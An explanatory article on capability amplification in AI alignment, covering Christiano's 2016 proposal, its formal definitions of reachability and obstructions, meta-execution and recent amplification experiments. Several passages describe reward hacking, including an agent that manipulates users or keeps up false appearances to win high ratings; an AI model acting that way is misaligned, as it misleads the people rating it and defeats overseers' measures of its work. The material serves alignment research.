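# Capability amplification: making a better policy from a weaker one, and using it to define an AI system's goals

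## What is capability amplification, and why was it proposed?

Capability amplification is a research problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does, and the task is to use one policy, with far more time and computation than it normally takes, to implement a better one. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in an October 2016 blog post, *Capability amplification*. He hoped a solution would let researchers define what a very capable AI system ought to do, even when no person can demonstrate the right behaviour or recognise it on sight.

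Policies come up mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its policy towards actions that bring in more reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, writes R(s, a) for the reward for taking action a in state s. The learner then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

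V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …],

which is the total reward it can expect if it starts in state s₀ and follows π from there. The formula leaves open what R should be. A designer has to supply it, and the learned policy is only as good as the match between high reward and good behaviour.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes two main sources of reward for training today's language models. One is human feedback, where people (or AI systems standing in for them) judge the model's outputs. The other is an automatic checker, which works for mathematics and code because a program can test the result. Other methods learn from what people do. In imitation learning, the program copies a human expert. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers which reward function the expert seems to be pursuing and then optimizes that function.

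In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano defines alignment narrowly, calling a system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the system's motives and not its competence, so a system that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator prefers them to oranges is aligned but mistaken. Christiano had earlier used "alignment" more broadly to mean building systems that share human values, which includes working out what those values are. The 2016 post, which uses the term "value alignment", dates from that earlier period.

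### Why intended behaviour is hard to define

Suppose someone wants an AI system to lay out a city better than any human planner could. Christiano uses urban planning as an example in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, and it helps show why he thinks the ordinary ways of specifying behaviour are not enough once a system is meant to outperform people.

A program that learns to copy expert planners can at best match them. More data and a better model can bring it up to their level but not past it, because any departure from what the experts would do counts as an error.

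The designer could instead have people score the system's plans. This can achieve somewhat more than copying people, since they can often recognise a good plan that they could not have drawn up. But it teaches the system to produce plans that sound good to people, and Christiano expects this to yield only human-level judgement. People may also score a good plan too low. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, describes an evaluator who has not mastered chess, criticises a computer's move, and later realises that the computer was right. Scoring a bad plan too high is more worrying. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe how an agent that learns to maximise the satisfaction users report may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

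In 2016 this was mostly a forecast. Developers now see it often, and the standard name for it is reward hacking, which means maximising the measured reward while bypassing the objective behind it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, points out that most measures in use are proxies. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation and unit tests stand in for working code, and AI systems learn to exploit the difference between the proxy and the real objective.

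Writing the goal down directly would be a massive project, in Christiano's view, because a precise statement of what people really want would be incredibly complicated. His examples of simple goals are picking the winning move in a game and minimising the probability that a bridge falls down. The first works because winning is all that matters in the game. The second leaves out nearly everything people want from a bridge, so a bridge closed to all traffic would score well on it. It is fairly easy to write an objective for an autonomous corporation that maximises profit, but extremely hard to write one for maintaining law and order. Christiano worries that only the tasks with easy objectives will get done well.

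The remaining option is to judge the system by what eventually happens. For the city, this means spending billions of dollars to build what the system proposes, then telling it which ideas worked. The results would still come too late to train on. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about economic policy, where a person might be able to judge a decision after watching several years of growth, but a system that needs many such judgements would learn very slowly. Christiano allows that long-term consequences might serve as a philosophical definition of good behaviour, but they are of little use as a problem for a machine-learning system to solve.

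The argument applies only to tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, where all the usual methods fail. Christiano and colleagues distinguish these from two other kinds of task. In one, a program can check the answer, as in Go or much of mathematics, so a system can go well beyond human ability without anyone having to define good behaviour in general. In the other, a person can supply the training signal, for example by labelling images or judging whether a car drives well.

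In *Directions and desiderata*, Christiano gives two objections to settling for human-level performance in that last group, with systems that plan cities about as well as people do. It would leave a huge amount of value unrealised, and it would last only as long as everyone with access to AI agreed to limit their own systems.

### Defining a transformation instead of a target

Christiano proposes defining a transformation that turns one policy into a better one, instead of asking what makes a policy good. One can start with a weak policy and apply the transformation repeatedly. Each application produces a slow system, so a round of training between applications is used to get a fast system from it. By convention, A is the weaker policy and A⁺ is the amplified policy that the transformation produces from A.

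In his illustration, A is a question-answering system. A person gets a question Q and a time limit, and may use A or any other tool to work out an answer. The limit might be eight hours in practice, but he uses twenty seconds to keep the example simple. A⁺(Q) is defined as the answer the person has when time runs out.

Let Q be the question of which is more soluble in water, table salt or table sugar. A cannot answer this. Asked directly, it returns "I don't know." So the person puts three smaller questions to it:

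1. How does one quantify water-solubility? A answers that one measures how much of the substance can dissolve in a fixed quantity of water.
2. How much table salt will dissolve in a litre of water? A answers 360 grams.
3. How much sugar will dissolve in a litre of water? A answers 2 kilograms.

Dividing 2,000 grams by 360 gives about 5.6, and the person replies that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt. That reply is A⁺(Q), and it is better than the one A gave alone.

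A had all the facts from the start, but it had no way to turn a comparison into a pair of measurements or to compare the two figures at the end. The person did both. The answer to the first sub-question determines the form of the other two. After hearing it, even someone with only a vague idea of solubility would know to ask for grams per litre. This process takes three calls to A and some human time instead of one call, so A⁺ is much slower than A, which the problem allows.

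No one wrote down what a good answer is. Christiano and colleagues later described the objective as implicit in how the person coordinates the copies of the system. Amplification is a candidate for defining an AI system's goals because its objective can be implicit in this way.

This small example explains the idea but gives little reason to believe that it works on hard questions, because this question happens to split into two look-ups and a division. The procedure also has no particular protection against bad sub-answers. If A had misplaced the decimal point by one digit and put salt at 3,600 grams, the person would have concluded just as confidently that salt is more soluble.

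### Origin and name

Christiano published the post on 2 October 2016, with support from a research programme of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute's public record of the grant, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), lists the amount as $50,000. The project was to study systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if involved. Christiano named two difficulties in the project summary. The system might predict the operator wrongly, and the operator might have to oversee domains too complex to reason about unaided, which is the difficulty amplification is meant to address.

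Kumar's profile of him, which the Institute published two days before the post appeared, describes a rough form of the idea. When people can no longer trust their own judgement of a machine, they get help from other machines. A less capable System 1 helps to evaluate a more capable System 2, and System 2 later helps to train System 3. System 1 can do this because it processes a great deal of information quickly. Human trainers provide input throughout, though their role shrinks.

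Christiano had previously called the process "bootstrapping" or "policy amplification", but he dropped both names as too broad. People use "bootstrapping" for many other things, and one can amplify properties of a policy other than its capability. He later wrote about two of these, reliability amplification, which lowers the chance that a mostly well-behaved policy fails, and security amplification, which makes it harder to find inputs that cause bad behaviour.

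The post reappeared on 20 January 2019 on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, as part of Christiano's sequence *Iterated Amplification* (2018). He put it in the part headed "What needs doing", directly after a post on reward engineering, the problem of designing an evaluation so that an agent that learns to score well also behaves well. The term's meaning has since loosened a little. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, cites the 2016 post in its textbook but defines amplification as enhancing the abilities of an overseer, human or AI, so that it can handle tasks too complex for a single overseer. This definition emphasizes better training signals, while Christiano's post emphasized specifying the goal.

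### Why Christiano preferred it to inverse reinforcement learning

Christiano considered defining the goals of powerful AI systems a key bottleneck for alignment, and he thought capability amplification was the most plausible way to do it. He thought inverse reinforcement learning was probably the best alternative, but his post objects in one sentence that it still faces hard philosophical problems and would probably need something like amplification in practice anyway.

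Christiano makes this case at length in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" version of the problem, a program has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find a reasonable representation of what that person wants. Christiano calls this version easy because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thinks it is still wide open. The program can already imitate the person perfectly by using the table. To do better than the person, it must know which entries are mistakes, so its success depends on its model of human error.

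Researchers' models of human error were crude. Some added random noise to the observations of the expert, while others assumed that people choose at random but favour better actions. Such models may be good enough for driving from one point to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Fitting the data more closely doesn't help, because a more accurate model of a person also reproduces the person's mistakes more accurately. If one asks what the human brain is in principle optimising, the most likely single answer is something like reproductive success, which is not the goal researchers were looking for.

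*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, supports this point formally. It shows that if nobody knows how rational an agent is, observing it in more environments cannot determine what it wants. The same behaviour fits both an agent that competently pursues one goal and an agent that consistently fails at the opposite one. Preferring simpler explanations does not determine which description is right.

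This seems to me-free ground for doubting inverse reinforcement learning from behaviour alone.

It leaves room for versions that add assumptions about how people err, but those assumptions are difficult to justify. It also does not show that amplification succeeds. Amplification avoids having to sort a table of behaviour into values and mistakes, because it asks what people conclude when they have more time and help, but those people still make mistakes. The two approaches may turn out to be similar. In *Directions and desiderata*, Christiano also mentions a hybrid that would apply inverse reinforcement learning to the steps of a person's thinking, then use the inferred values to carry out a longer deliberation.

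Despite his preference, he was not optimistic about progress. Although he argued that amplification is easier than alignment as a whole, he closed the 2016 post by calling it less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined. He thought it was unlikely to be a good direction for machine-learning researchers interested in value alignment, but possibly a good one for people with a philosophical focus who wanted to work on a neglected problem. He saw part of the work as understanding what good reasoning is and how it is composed of simpler steps. Liam Donovan, a reader of the 2019 version, commented that the assessment of tractability was very surprising, having taken the rest of the sequence to imply that the problem was tractable and an excellent direction for research.

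Christiano did not strictly follow his own advice. By 2018 he was at OpenAI, working with Shlegeris and Amodei to train neural networks by iterated amplification. But in those experiments a hand-coded algorithm, rather than a person, broke down the questions, so the work did not show whether people can decompose messy real-world problems.

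## How is the problem stated formally?

Christiano first defines what it means to implement A⁺. A process must take in an observation o[1] and return an action a[1], then take in o[2] and return a[2], and so on. The next observation arrives as soon as the process submits an action. The salt-and-sugar example had only one observation (the question) and one action (the answer), but the definition also covers a long conversation or a game of chess.

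The process may start any number of agents that use A, interact with them and copy them. People can add their own thinking and tools, and can ignore A if it is easier to work from scratch. The main constraint is time. Christiano allows one day for the process and assumes that A takes one second per episode, where an episode is a complete run from the first observation to the last. The process could therefore run A up to 86,400 times in a row, and far more often with parallel copies. Once the day is over, the process responds to every further observation with a "nil" action, which does nothing. So one way for a policy to be better is to handle a longer sequence of observations.

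The definition works even without an AI system to start from. The trivial policy ∅ always returns nil, so ∅⁺ is whatever people can do from scratch in a day.

### Comparing policies

Christiano writes A ⪰ B if people are at least as happy with policy A as with policy B in every situation they think might arise in practice. This leaves many pairs of policies unranked. Suppose each policy has one score for chemistry and one for law. A policy that scores (3, 1) is better than one that scores (2, 1), but it can't be ranked against one that scores (1, 5). Such a relation is a partial order, or a preorder if different policies can tie.

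This standard is demanding because A⁺ counts as better only if it is no worse than A at anything. One way to avoid getting worse is to pass the whole observation to A and return A's answer. This requires someone to recognise the cases where A's own answer is the best available, and some procedures rule it out for safety reasons.

Christiano discusses such a procedure in *Universality and security amplification*, one that breaks every input into small pieces so that nobody reads anything complex enough to manipulate them. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, had raised the case of a person who learned to translate French from many example sentences and can use the skill but cannot split it into steps. If no translator ever sees a whole sentence, the translations get worse, and after enough rounds the system may know no French at all and only suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano proposes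 to keep breaking tasks down. He thinks the loss may be acceptable if the system learns to make good use of outside expertise. But an A⁺ that has lost this skill does not satisfy A⁺ ⪰ A, however much it improves at other tasks.

Hoagy, a commenter on Christiano's post, suggested comparing policies by how happy people are with them on average, over the situations they expect to arise. Each policy then gets a single number, so any two can be compared, and the loss of French can be weighed against the gains. Hoagy acknowledged that this is much weaker. For example, a change might make a policy one point better in 99 equally likely situations and 50 points worse in the hundredth. The average rises by 0.49 points, but few people would want the change if the policy does something irreversible in the hundredth situation. The average also depends on a forecast of which situations will come up, and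 people will probably use a more capable policy in new ones. Averaging seems fine for measuring progress in an experiment, but guarantees about every case need the stricter ordering.

### Reachability

Each new round of amplification has to start from a fast policy, so Christiano fixes a class 𝒜 of policies that people can implement efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. A policy C in 𝒜 is reachable from A if either

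- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
- there is some B in 𝒜 that is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

Equivalently, 𝒜 contains a chain of policies A = B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ = C with Bᵢ⁺ ⪰ Bᵢ₊₁ for every i < n. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅.

The post also says in words that each policy in the chain is "no better than" the amplification of the previous one. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out that this is a different condition if ⪰ is only a partial order. Suppose that amplification adds one point to each of the two scores, so that (1, 1) becomes (2, 2). The policy (1, 9) is no better than (2, 2), because it is worse at chemistry, so the wording allows a step to it. Amplifying (1, 9) gives (2, 10), and (9, 9) is no better than that, because it is worse at law. Two steps therefore lead from (1, 1) to (9, 9), though amplification contributed almost nothing. Shah's rewording requires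 the amplification of each policy to be at least as good as the next policy. The definition in symbols already requires this, so only the paraphrase needs correcting.

Shah first expected a simpler definition, in which C is reachable from A if amplifying A repeatedly, without returning to 𝒜, eventually gives something at least as good as C. He noted that this relation is not transitive. For example, suppose policies have levels, and level 3 amplifies to 5, level 5 only to 5 again, and level 4 to 7. Then level 4 is reachable from level 3, and level 7 from level 4, but level 7 is not reachable from level 3 because repeated amplification from there never gets past 5. Christiano's definition avoids this by allowing a step down from 5 to 4, so the chain 3, 4, 7 is valid.

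Chris Leong objected to this step down, arguing that if a worse policy can amplify better than a better one, the definition is not very useful without an algorithm for choosing which worse policy to amplify. He doubted that this problem is tractable. Hoagy agreed, adding that exponentially many policies are no better than A⁺ and that there is no clear way to find the ones that amplify well.

Amplifying a weaker policy might give a better result than amplifying a stronger one. For example, a policy that guesses whenever it is unsure might get a few more answers right than one that returns "I don't know", but a person may be able to build more on the second, since they can tell when to look elsewhere. This could not happen if amplification were monotone, meaning that A ⪰ B always implies A⁺ ⪰ B⁺, but the definition doesn't guarantee that. Without monotonicity, "C is reachable" only means that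 a suitable chain exists, and finding the chain may be hopeless.

### Obstructions and duality

An obstruction is a split of 𝒜 into two non-empty sets, a lower set 𝓛 and an upper set 𝓗, such that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 never produces something at least as good as even one policy in 𝓗. In symbols, B⁺ ⪰ D is false for every B in 𝓛 and every D in 𝓗.

Christiano calls obstructions dual to reachability. For two different policies A and C in 𝒜, C is unreachable from A exactly when some obstruction has A in its lower set and C in its upper set. The post does not spell out the proof, which is short.

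First, suppose C is not reachable from A. Let 𝓛 contain A and everything reachable from A, and let 𝓗 contain the rest of 𝒜, including C. If 𝓛 and 𝓗 did not form an obstruction, there would be some B in 𝓛 and D in 𝓗 with B⁺ ⪰ D. If B is A, then D is reachable from A in one step. Otherwise, a chain leads from A to B, and adding D to it gives a chain from A to D. Either way, D is reachable from A and so belongs in 𝓛, which contradicts D being in 𝓗.

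Conversely, suppose an obstruction has A in 𝓛 and C in 𝓗, and suppose there were a chain from A to C. The chain starts in 𝓛 and ends in 𝓗, so it has a first member D in 𝓗. The member just before D, call it B, is in 𝓛, and B⁺ ⪰ D because B and D are neighbours in the chain. An obstruction rules this out, so there is no such chain.

The proof uses no property of ⪰ and no fact about how amplification works. We can picture each policy as a point, with an arrow from B to D whenever B⁺ ⪰ D. An obstruction is then a line that no arrow crosses upwards. It rules out every chain, including those that nobody would know how to find, so it remains a sound negative result despite Leong's objection, even if reachability is too generous as a positive one.

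For a toy example, let 𝒜 contain one policy at each level from 0 to 10, with higher levels better. Level 0 amplifies to 1, and every other level doubles, up to a ceiling of 8. Starting from 0, four amplifications give

0 → 1 → 2 → 4 → 8,

and a fifth gives 8 again. The levels in between are reachable too. Level 3 is reachable because level 2 amplifies to 4, and levels 5, 6 and 7 are reachable because level 4 amplifies to 8. So everything from 0 to 8 is reachable from 0, and {0, …, 8} against {9, 10} is an obstruction.

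Splitting the levels into {0, …, 9} and {10} also gives an obstruction, since even level 9 amplifies only to 8. But this obstruction is less informative for someone starting at 0, because it leaves open whether they can reach 9. Christiano wants research to produce an amplification strategy that reaches many policies and a matching obstruction that shows no others can be reached. In the toy example, the doubling strategy matches the split between 8 and 9.

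An obstruction can also come from gaps in 𝒜. Suppose networks of the chosen size can only realise levels 0, 1, 2, 5 and 8. A policy at level 2 still amplifies to level 4, but 𝒜 has no policy at level 3 or 4, and level 4 is not good enough to yield level 5, so the chain stops at level 2. A⁺ therefore has to be better than A by enough to yield a better policy in 𝒜.

Christiano also defines obstructions using a function L that assigns a real number to each policy. L is an obstruction if, for some threshold ℓ, it splits the policies into two sets that form an obstruction. The sets can be either L(A) ≤ ℓ and L(A) > ℓ, or L(A) < ℓ and L(A) ≥ ℓ. In the toy example, L is the level, and the sets are L(A) ≤ 8 and L(A) > 8.

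The second kind matters when progress slows without stopping. Suppose amplification halves the distance to 1 for any policy below 1, taking a policy from 0 to ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, and takes a policy at 1 to 2. Every step is an improvement, but no finite chain starting below 1 reaches 1, so the policies below 1 and those at or above 1 form an obstruction. A split that puts 1 in the lower set is not an obstruction, because 1 amplifies to 2.

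More generally, if repeating a procedure endlessly approaches a fixed point Ω, anything Ω cannot do is out of the procedure's reach. After finding an obstruction, Christiano would next ask whether anyone can sensibly define good behaviour for the policies in 𝓗. A commenter called rmoehn found this circular, because separating 𝓗 from the other policies already depends on a notion of good behaviour.

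Some results give lower bounds on what amplification can achieve. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, studied an idealised setting based on HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), a tree of people who can each put questions to further copies of the same arrangement. He first proved that amplification in this setting can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP* he extended this to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. These proofs give a lower bound for computational problems with definite answers, but not a matching obstruction. They also don't show that real training would find the strategies they describe.

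### A function that only one person can evaluate

Christiano illustrates an obstruction by imagining that his brain encodes a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every finite string of bits. The only way to evaluate f is to read him a string at one bit per second, after which he gives the value of f on it. Suppose the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, and let 𝓛 be the set of policies that people could implement if they had a table of f for strings of up to N bits.

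Amplifying a policy A in 𝓛 produces another policy in 𝓛. Anyone with the table can simulate every copy of A, because A is in 𝓛. They can also simulate Christiano's part in the procedure, because he hears at most N bits before time runs out. So the table is enough to simulate all of A⁺, with no further information about f. Repeating the procedure doesn't change this.

If N is 3, for instance, the table lists 14 values of f, covering the two one-bit strings, the four two-bit strings and the eight three-bit strings. It gives no information about f for the 16 four-bit strings, because a random function's values are independent. Using more copies doesn't help, because although two copies can find f for two different three-bit strings, those values give no information about f for the six-bit string made by joining the two strings.

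How much this matters depends on what f encodes, and Christiano considers three cases. If the bits are noise, it doesn't matter, because any other random bits would work as well.

If they encode what a person values, Christiano thinks this is not so bad. An agent may need more than a day with someone to learn what they value, but it could still understand that people want to avoid anything terrible, stay in control of the agents they build, and keep those agents competitive. It could act on this until it learned more. He concedes that if its idea of "terrible" were crude, it would have to be very cautious or risk doing terrible things in the short term, but he does not consider this catastrophic. A commenter, Dmitriy Zelenskiy, disagreed, arguing that computers think so much faster than people that formal control might not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano's reassurance does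 seem to depend on the agent's crude idea being good enough until it learns more.

In the worst case, f encodes how to act effectively, for example how to make accurate predictions, and a policy that can compute f may outcompete every policy that amplification can reach. The translator's French is a more realistic example than a random function in one person's head, because it is a useful skill that the translator can only use as a whole. Some knowledge also takes longer than a day to acquire, such as general relativity for someone who has never studied calculus.

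The example has a gap if we apply the definition of an obstruction literally. Suppose 𝒜 contains a network B that is useless in any situation likely to arise, but returns f(x) for some long strings x when they follow a certain password. People would be at least as happy with A⁺ as with B in practice, so A⁺ ⪰ B, and a chain may step to B. A procedure that includes the password could then use B to evaluate f on strings longer than N bits. This is an extreme form of Leong's problem, since B is a worse policy that amplifies better.

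But nobody could train B, because nobody has those values of f to train it on. A natural fix is to allow a step from A only to the policy that some specified training method produces from A⁺. The argument then works, as long as the training method adds no information about f. This also answers Leong's request for a way of choosing the next policy, although the policy it produces may be a poor choice.

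A similar closure result holds in the theory of computation. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) considers an agent that uses a fixed source of answers and can revise its solver, its evaluator and even the procedure that improves them. If the revisions are computable from that source, any resulting decision procedure can solve only problems that were already computable from it. Lu distinguishes between whether a solver exists and whether the agent can select it. Any finite list of answers can be written into a program, so a program containing the right list exists from the start, but a learner without those answers cannot tell which program it is. The same applies to the network with the password. Lu's result ignores running time, so it does not limit practical improvement, whereas the limit in Christiano's example comes from the N seconds available.

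### Blind spots in repeated sampling

A simple amplification procedure for today's language models is to run the model several times on the same task and pick the best attempt. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, analyse its limits. Let q(x) be the probability that a single attempt at task x succeeds. Then k independent attempts include at least one success with probability

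1 − (1 − q(x))ᵏ.

If q(x) is 0.1, eight attempts include a success about 57% of the time and fifty attempts more than 99% of the time. If q(x) is zero, which the paper calls a blind spot, the model never succeeds, however many attempts it makes. Even with a perfect way of picking among attempts, the success rate over all tasks can only approach the share of tasks for which q(x) is above zero. This share behaves like Christiano's function L, since sampling and picking cannot increase it.

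Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested the procedure on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of them in a single attempt. At least one of eight attempts was correct for 79.0% of the tasks, and at least one of sixteen for 79.2%. The remaining fifth may not be true blind spots, even though the success rate barely rose after eight attempts, because a task that the model solves once in a thousand attempts would usually still be unsolved after sixteen.

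The system also has to recognise a correct attempt when it has one. The paper illustrates this with a task where all but one of M possible answers are sound and the model proposes each equally often. A selector with no information about which answer is bad cannot reliably do better than chance at telling it from the sound ones, and more samples don't help.

A weak signal can still be enough. If a comparison between a good and a bad answer favours the good one with probability ½ + σ, the majority of r independent comparisons is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). With σ = 0.1, 151 comparisons bring the error probability below 5%. In the main experiment, the selector used AI judges without access to the hidden tests and reached 76.4%, most of the way from 67.0% to 79.0%.

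For a fixed set of attempts by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, giving the judge access to the code repository raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6%. Repeating the comparisons cannot replace this information if the judge makes the same mistake each time, because the bound assumes that the comparisons are independent.

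## How can a weak policy be made into a stronger one?

When a system samples a model repeatedly, the attempts don't build on each other. But in an appendix to the 2016 post, Christiano sketches four procedures in which copies of A work on a task together. He calls the first three warm-ups, and each extends the one before.

### Four schemes

The simplest method is preprocessing. For each observation, the process starts a new agent that runs A and asks it to think about the observation and write a hint for a copy of itself that has to respond. It then deletes this agent and gives the observation and the hint to a second agent running A, the "leader", whose action becomes the action of A⁺. For the salt-and-sugar question, the hint might be to compare grams per litre. Together, the two agents have twice as long to think as A alone, and Christiano thinks it shouldn't be hard to write a hint that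 is better than none. That is plausible on average, but a leader that trusts a misleading hint may do worse than A would without one, and then A⁺ ⪰ A does not hold.

In the second scheme, the leader chooses what to ask. It can create agents, copy them and question any of them, and it sees each reply before choosing its next step. Preprocessing is the special case where the leader creates one agent and asks it for a hint. Copying is useful because agents remember what they have seen. For example, a leader could have one agent read a contract, then copy that agent five times and ask each copy a different question, so that no answer influences the others.

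In the salt-and-sugar example, a person came up with the sub-questions, but here the leader runs A, so A has to produce them. If A is the trivial policy ∅, every agent returns nil and the whole arrangement does too, so people have to do the first round.

The third scheme, recursion, lets every agent create and question further agents. It also lets messages contain pointers to agents. Whoever receives a pointer can question that agent without first reading everything the agent has read. Pointers allow messages of any size, because agents can build a data structure out of other agents and send a pointer to its root. If each agent holds ten pointers, there are 10,000 agents four levels below the root, and each could hold one page of a large archive.

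Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), pointed out that the recursion never ends, and nobody does any work, if each person passes the question on unchanged. It does end if people answer what they can and split the rest into simpler questions. *Universality and security amplification* assumes a formal measure of complexity, so that a group can answer a query by breaking it into less complex pieces until the pieces are too simple to divide.

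Christiano calls the last scheme universal amplification. It adds a large external memory and the ability to run programs. The process writes the observation into the memory and gives the leader only its location. Any agent can run a program on the memory and see its output, and the leader can use a program's output as its action. So neither the observation nor the action has to fit into what one run of A can read or write. Agents can leave sorting and arithmetic to ordinary code, and they can refer each other to places in memory, for instance to ask whether the data there look random. With enough time and memory, the scheme can run any program, so the remaining limit is whether agents running A can come up with the right one.

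### Meta-execution

Christiano later called meta-execution his best proposal, describing it as essentially a formalization of the universal scheme. Its basic object is a message, which consists of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. The process starts with a tree of messages that represents a question such as what an agent in a given state should do after receiving a given input. An agent running A sees only the root of this tree at first, and it can do four things:

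- follow a pointer to look at another part of the tree
- create a new agent
- send an agent a message and see the reply
- finish by composing a reply, which goes to whoever asked.

Suppose the input is a sentence. The first agent sees only a message like "the string with this list of characters", where the list is a pointer. Other agents split the list into words, and the sentence becomes a list of pointers to agents that have each seen one word. Further agents work out the sentence's structure, for example that it is a claim that some thing lacks some property, and they follow the pointers only when they need to know which thing or which property. The system might therefore understand the sentence even though no agent has read all of it or followed the whole line of reasoning. The system also produces its output gradually. It works out the first character of the answer, then the rest of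 the string, and it can reduce both tasks to yes-or-no questions.

Messages and agents never change. When an agent answers a question, the process keeps the original agent and adds a second one that remembers the exchange, so no one can alter an object that someone else is using. Each agent also has a limited budget of operations, perhaps a billion for the first agent. Viewing or sending a message uses one operation, and an agent that asks a question must send part of its budget with the question. An agent that runs out must reply immediately, even if only to explain that it needs more.

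Christiano hoped that these restrictions would also make A⁺ harder to manipulate, but he later concluded that meta-execution could not achieve this on its own. The restrictions can also reduce capability, as with the translator who can only translate whole sentences.

### Dividing problems and finding good steps

These schemes specify how agents communicate, but not what they should ask each other. Christiano suggests two ways to work on this, which he calls collaboration and philosophy. The first is to study how a group of agents running A can break a problem into smaller pieces and solve harder problems than they could independently. The second is to look for the simple steps that make up good reasoning. His example is mathematical proof, which relates a hard problem to a long sequence of simple steps, and he thinks there may be more general ideas like it.

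Vaniver's example of a mathematical conjecture involves both. Someone who can't prove the conjecture notices that it would follow from three lemmas and passes each lemma to someone else. The person who gets the first lemma may in turn see that it would follow from three smaller ones. Eventually the lemmas are easy enough to prove directly, and each proof goes back to the person who asked for it, until the first person can prove the conjecture.

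Handing out the lemmas is the collaborative part, and it is fairly simple. The group can rely on the result because of what people already know about logic. If the lemmas are true and the final step is valid, the conjecture is true, and a person can check that step without reading the proofs of the lemmas. Nobody has a comparable rule for city planning. A planner can divide the work into housing, transport and budgets, but good answers for all three may still combine into a bad plan for the city. Even in mathematics, the rules of proof don't tell anyone which lemmas to try.

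### What a tree of questions costs

Suppose that every agent asks ten sub-questions, down to depth d, where agents answer directly. The number of calls to A is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10ᵈ.

If each call takes one second and the calls run one after another, depth 3 needs 1,111 calls and about 19 minutes. Depth 4 takes about 3 hours, and depth 5 takes about 31 hours, over Christiano's one-day limit. The tree can be deeper if each agent asks fewer sub-questions. With three, as in the salt-and-sugar example, depth 9 takes about 8 hours and depth 10 slightly more than a day.

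Running copies in parallel saves time but not computation, and the time saved is limited because some questions have to wait for others, as in the salt-and-sugar example. If every agent has to wait for one answer before asking its other nine questions together, the time roughly doubles with each level instead of growing tenfold. A tree of depth 5 then takes about a minute, but it still needs 111,111 calls. Many of these calls may be duplicates. Vaniver noted that people in different branches could prove the same lemma thousands of times, which a shared memory might prevent.

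A commenter called cousin_it asked what HCH, with people in place of A, could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and a day of thinking per person. That comes to 1.1 billion days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that this would be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, if people could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

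Because a deep tree of questions takes so many calls, iterated amplification trains a fast policy to match the amplified one after every round. If the match were perfect, the next round would need only one level of questions (eleven calls) to get the effect of a deeper tree.

### Recursive Language Models

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and its answers tend to get worse as the prompt gets longer, even within that limit. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) addresses this by keeping the prompt outside the model, as a variable in a Python session. The system gives the model only the prompt's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code, receives a shortened version of the output, and writes more code. This code can call a language model on any part of the prompt, including inside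 a loop, so a few lines can launch thousands of calls. The process ends when the code stores a final answer.

At recursion depth 0, the model can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary language models. At greater depths, the models it calls get their own Python sessions and can make further calls.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design with GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, and used the smaller GPT-5-mini for sub-calls. In their version of BrowseComp-Plus, the system must combine facts from several documents in a set of 1,000, which totals 6 to 11 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In OOLONG, it must label nearly every entry in a long list and aggregate the labels, and in OOLONG-Pairs, it must consider nearly every pair of entries. The scores are out of 100.

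| System | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents don't fit into its 272,000-token context window. Almost all of the improvement came from storing the documents outside the model and letting it search them with code. Sub-calls added only a few points. They matter more for OOLONG, because simple code can't judge what an entry means, so a system without sub-calls has to rely on keywords. On OOLONG-Pairs, the score rose with every level. But that test has only 20 queries and OOLONG has 50 tasks, so I would not draw any conclusion from the difference between 56 and 58.

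A run on BrowseComp-Plus at depth 1 cost $0.99 on average, while having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. Across tasks, the median run was cheaper than a plain call to GPT-5, but the average was higher because of a few expensive runs in which an answer was hard to find.

Deeper recursion did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, improved from 36.0 to 48.0 on OOLONG at depth 1, then fell to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which deeper recursion spreads to the sub-calls. With a policy this unreliable, adding levels of recursion can make A⁺ worse than A.

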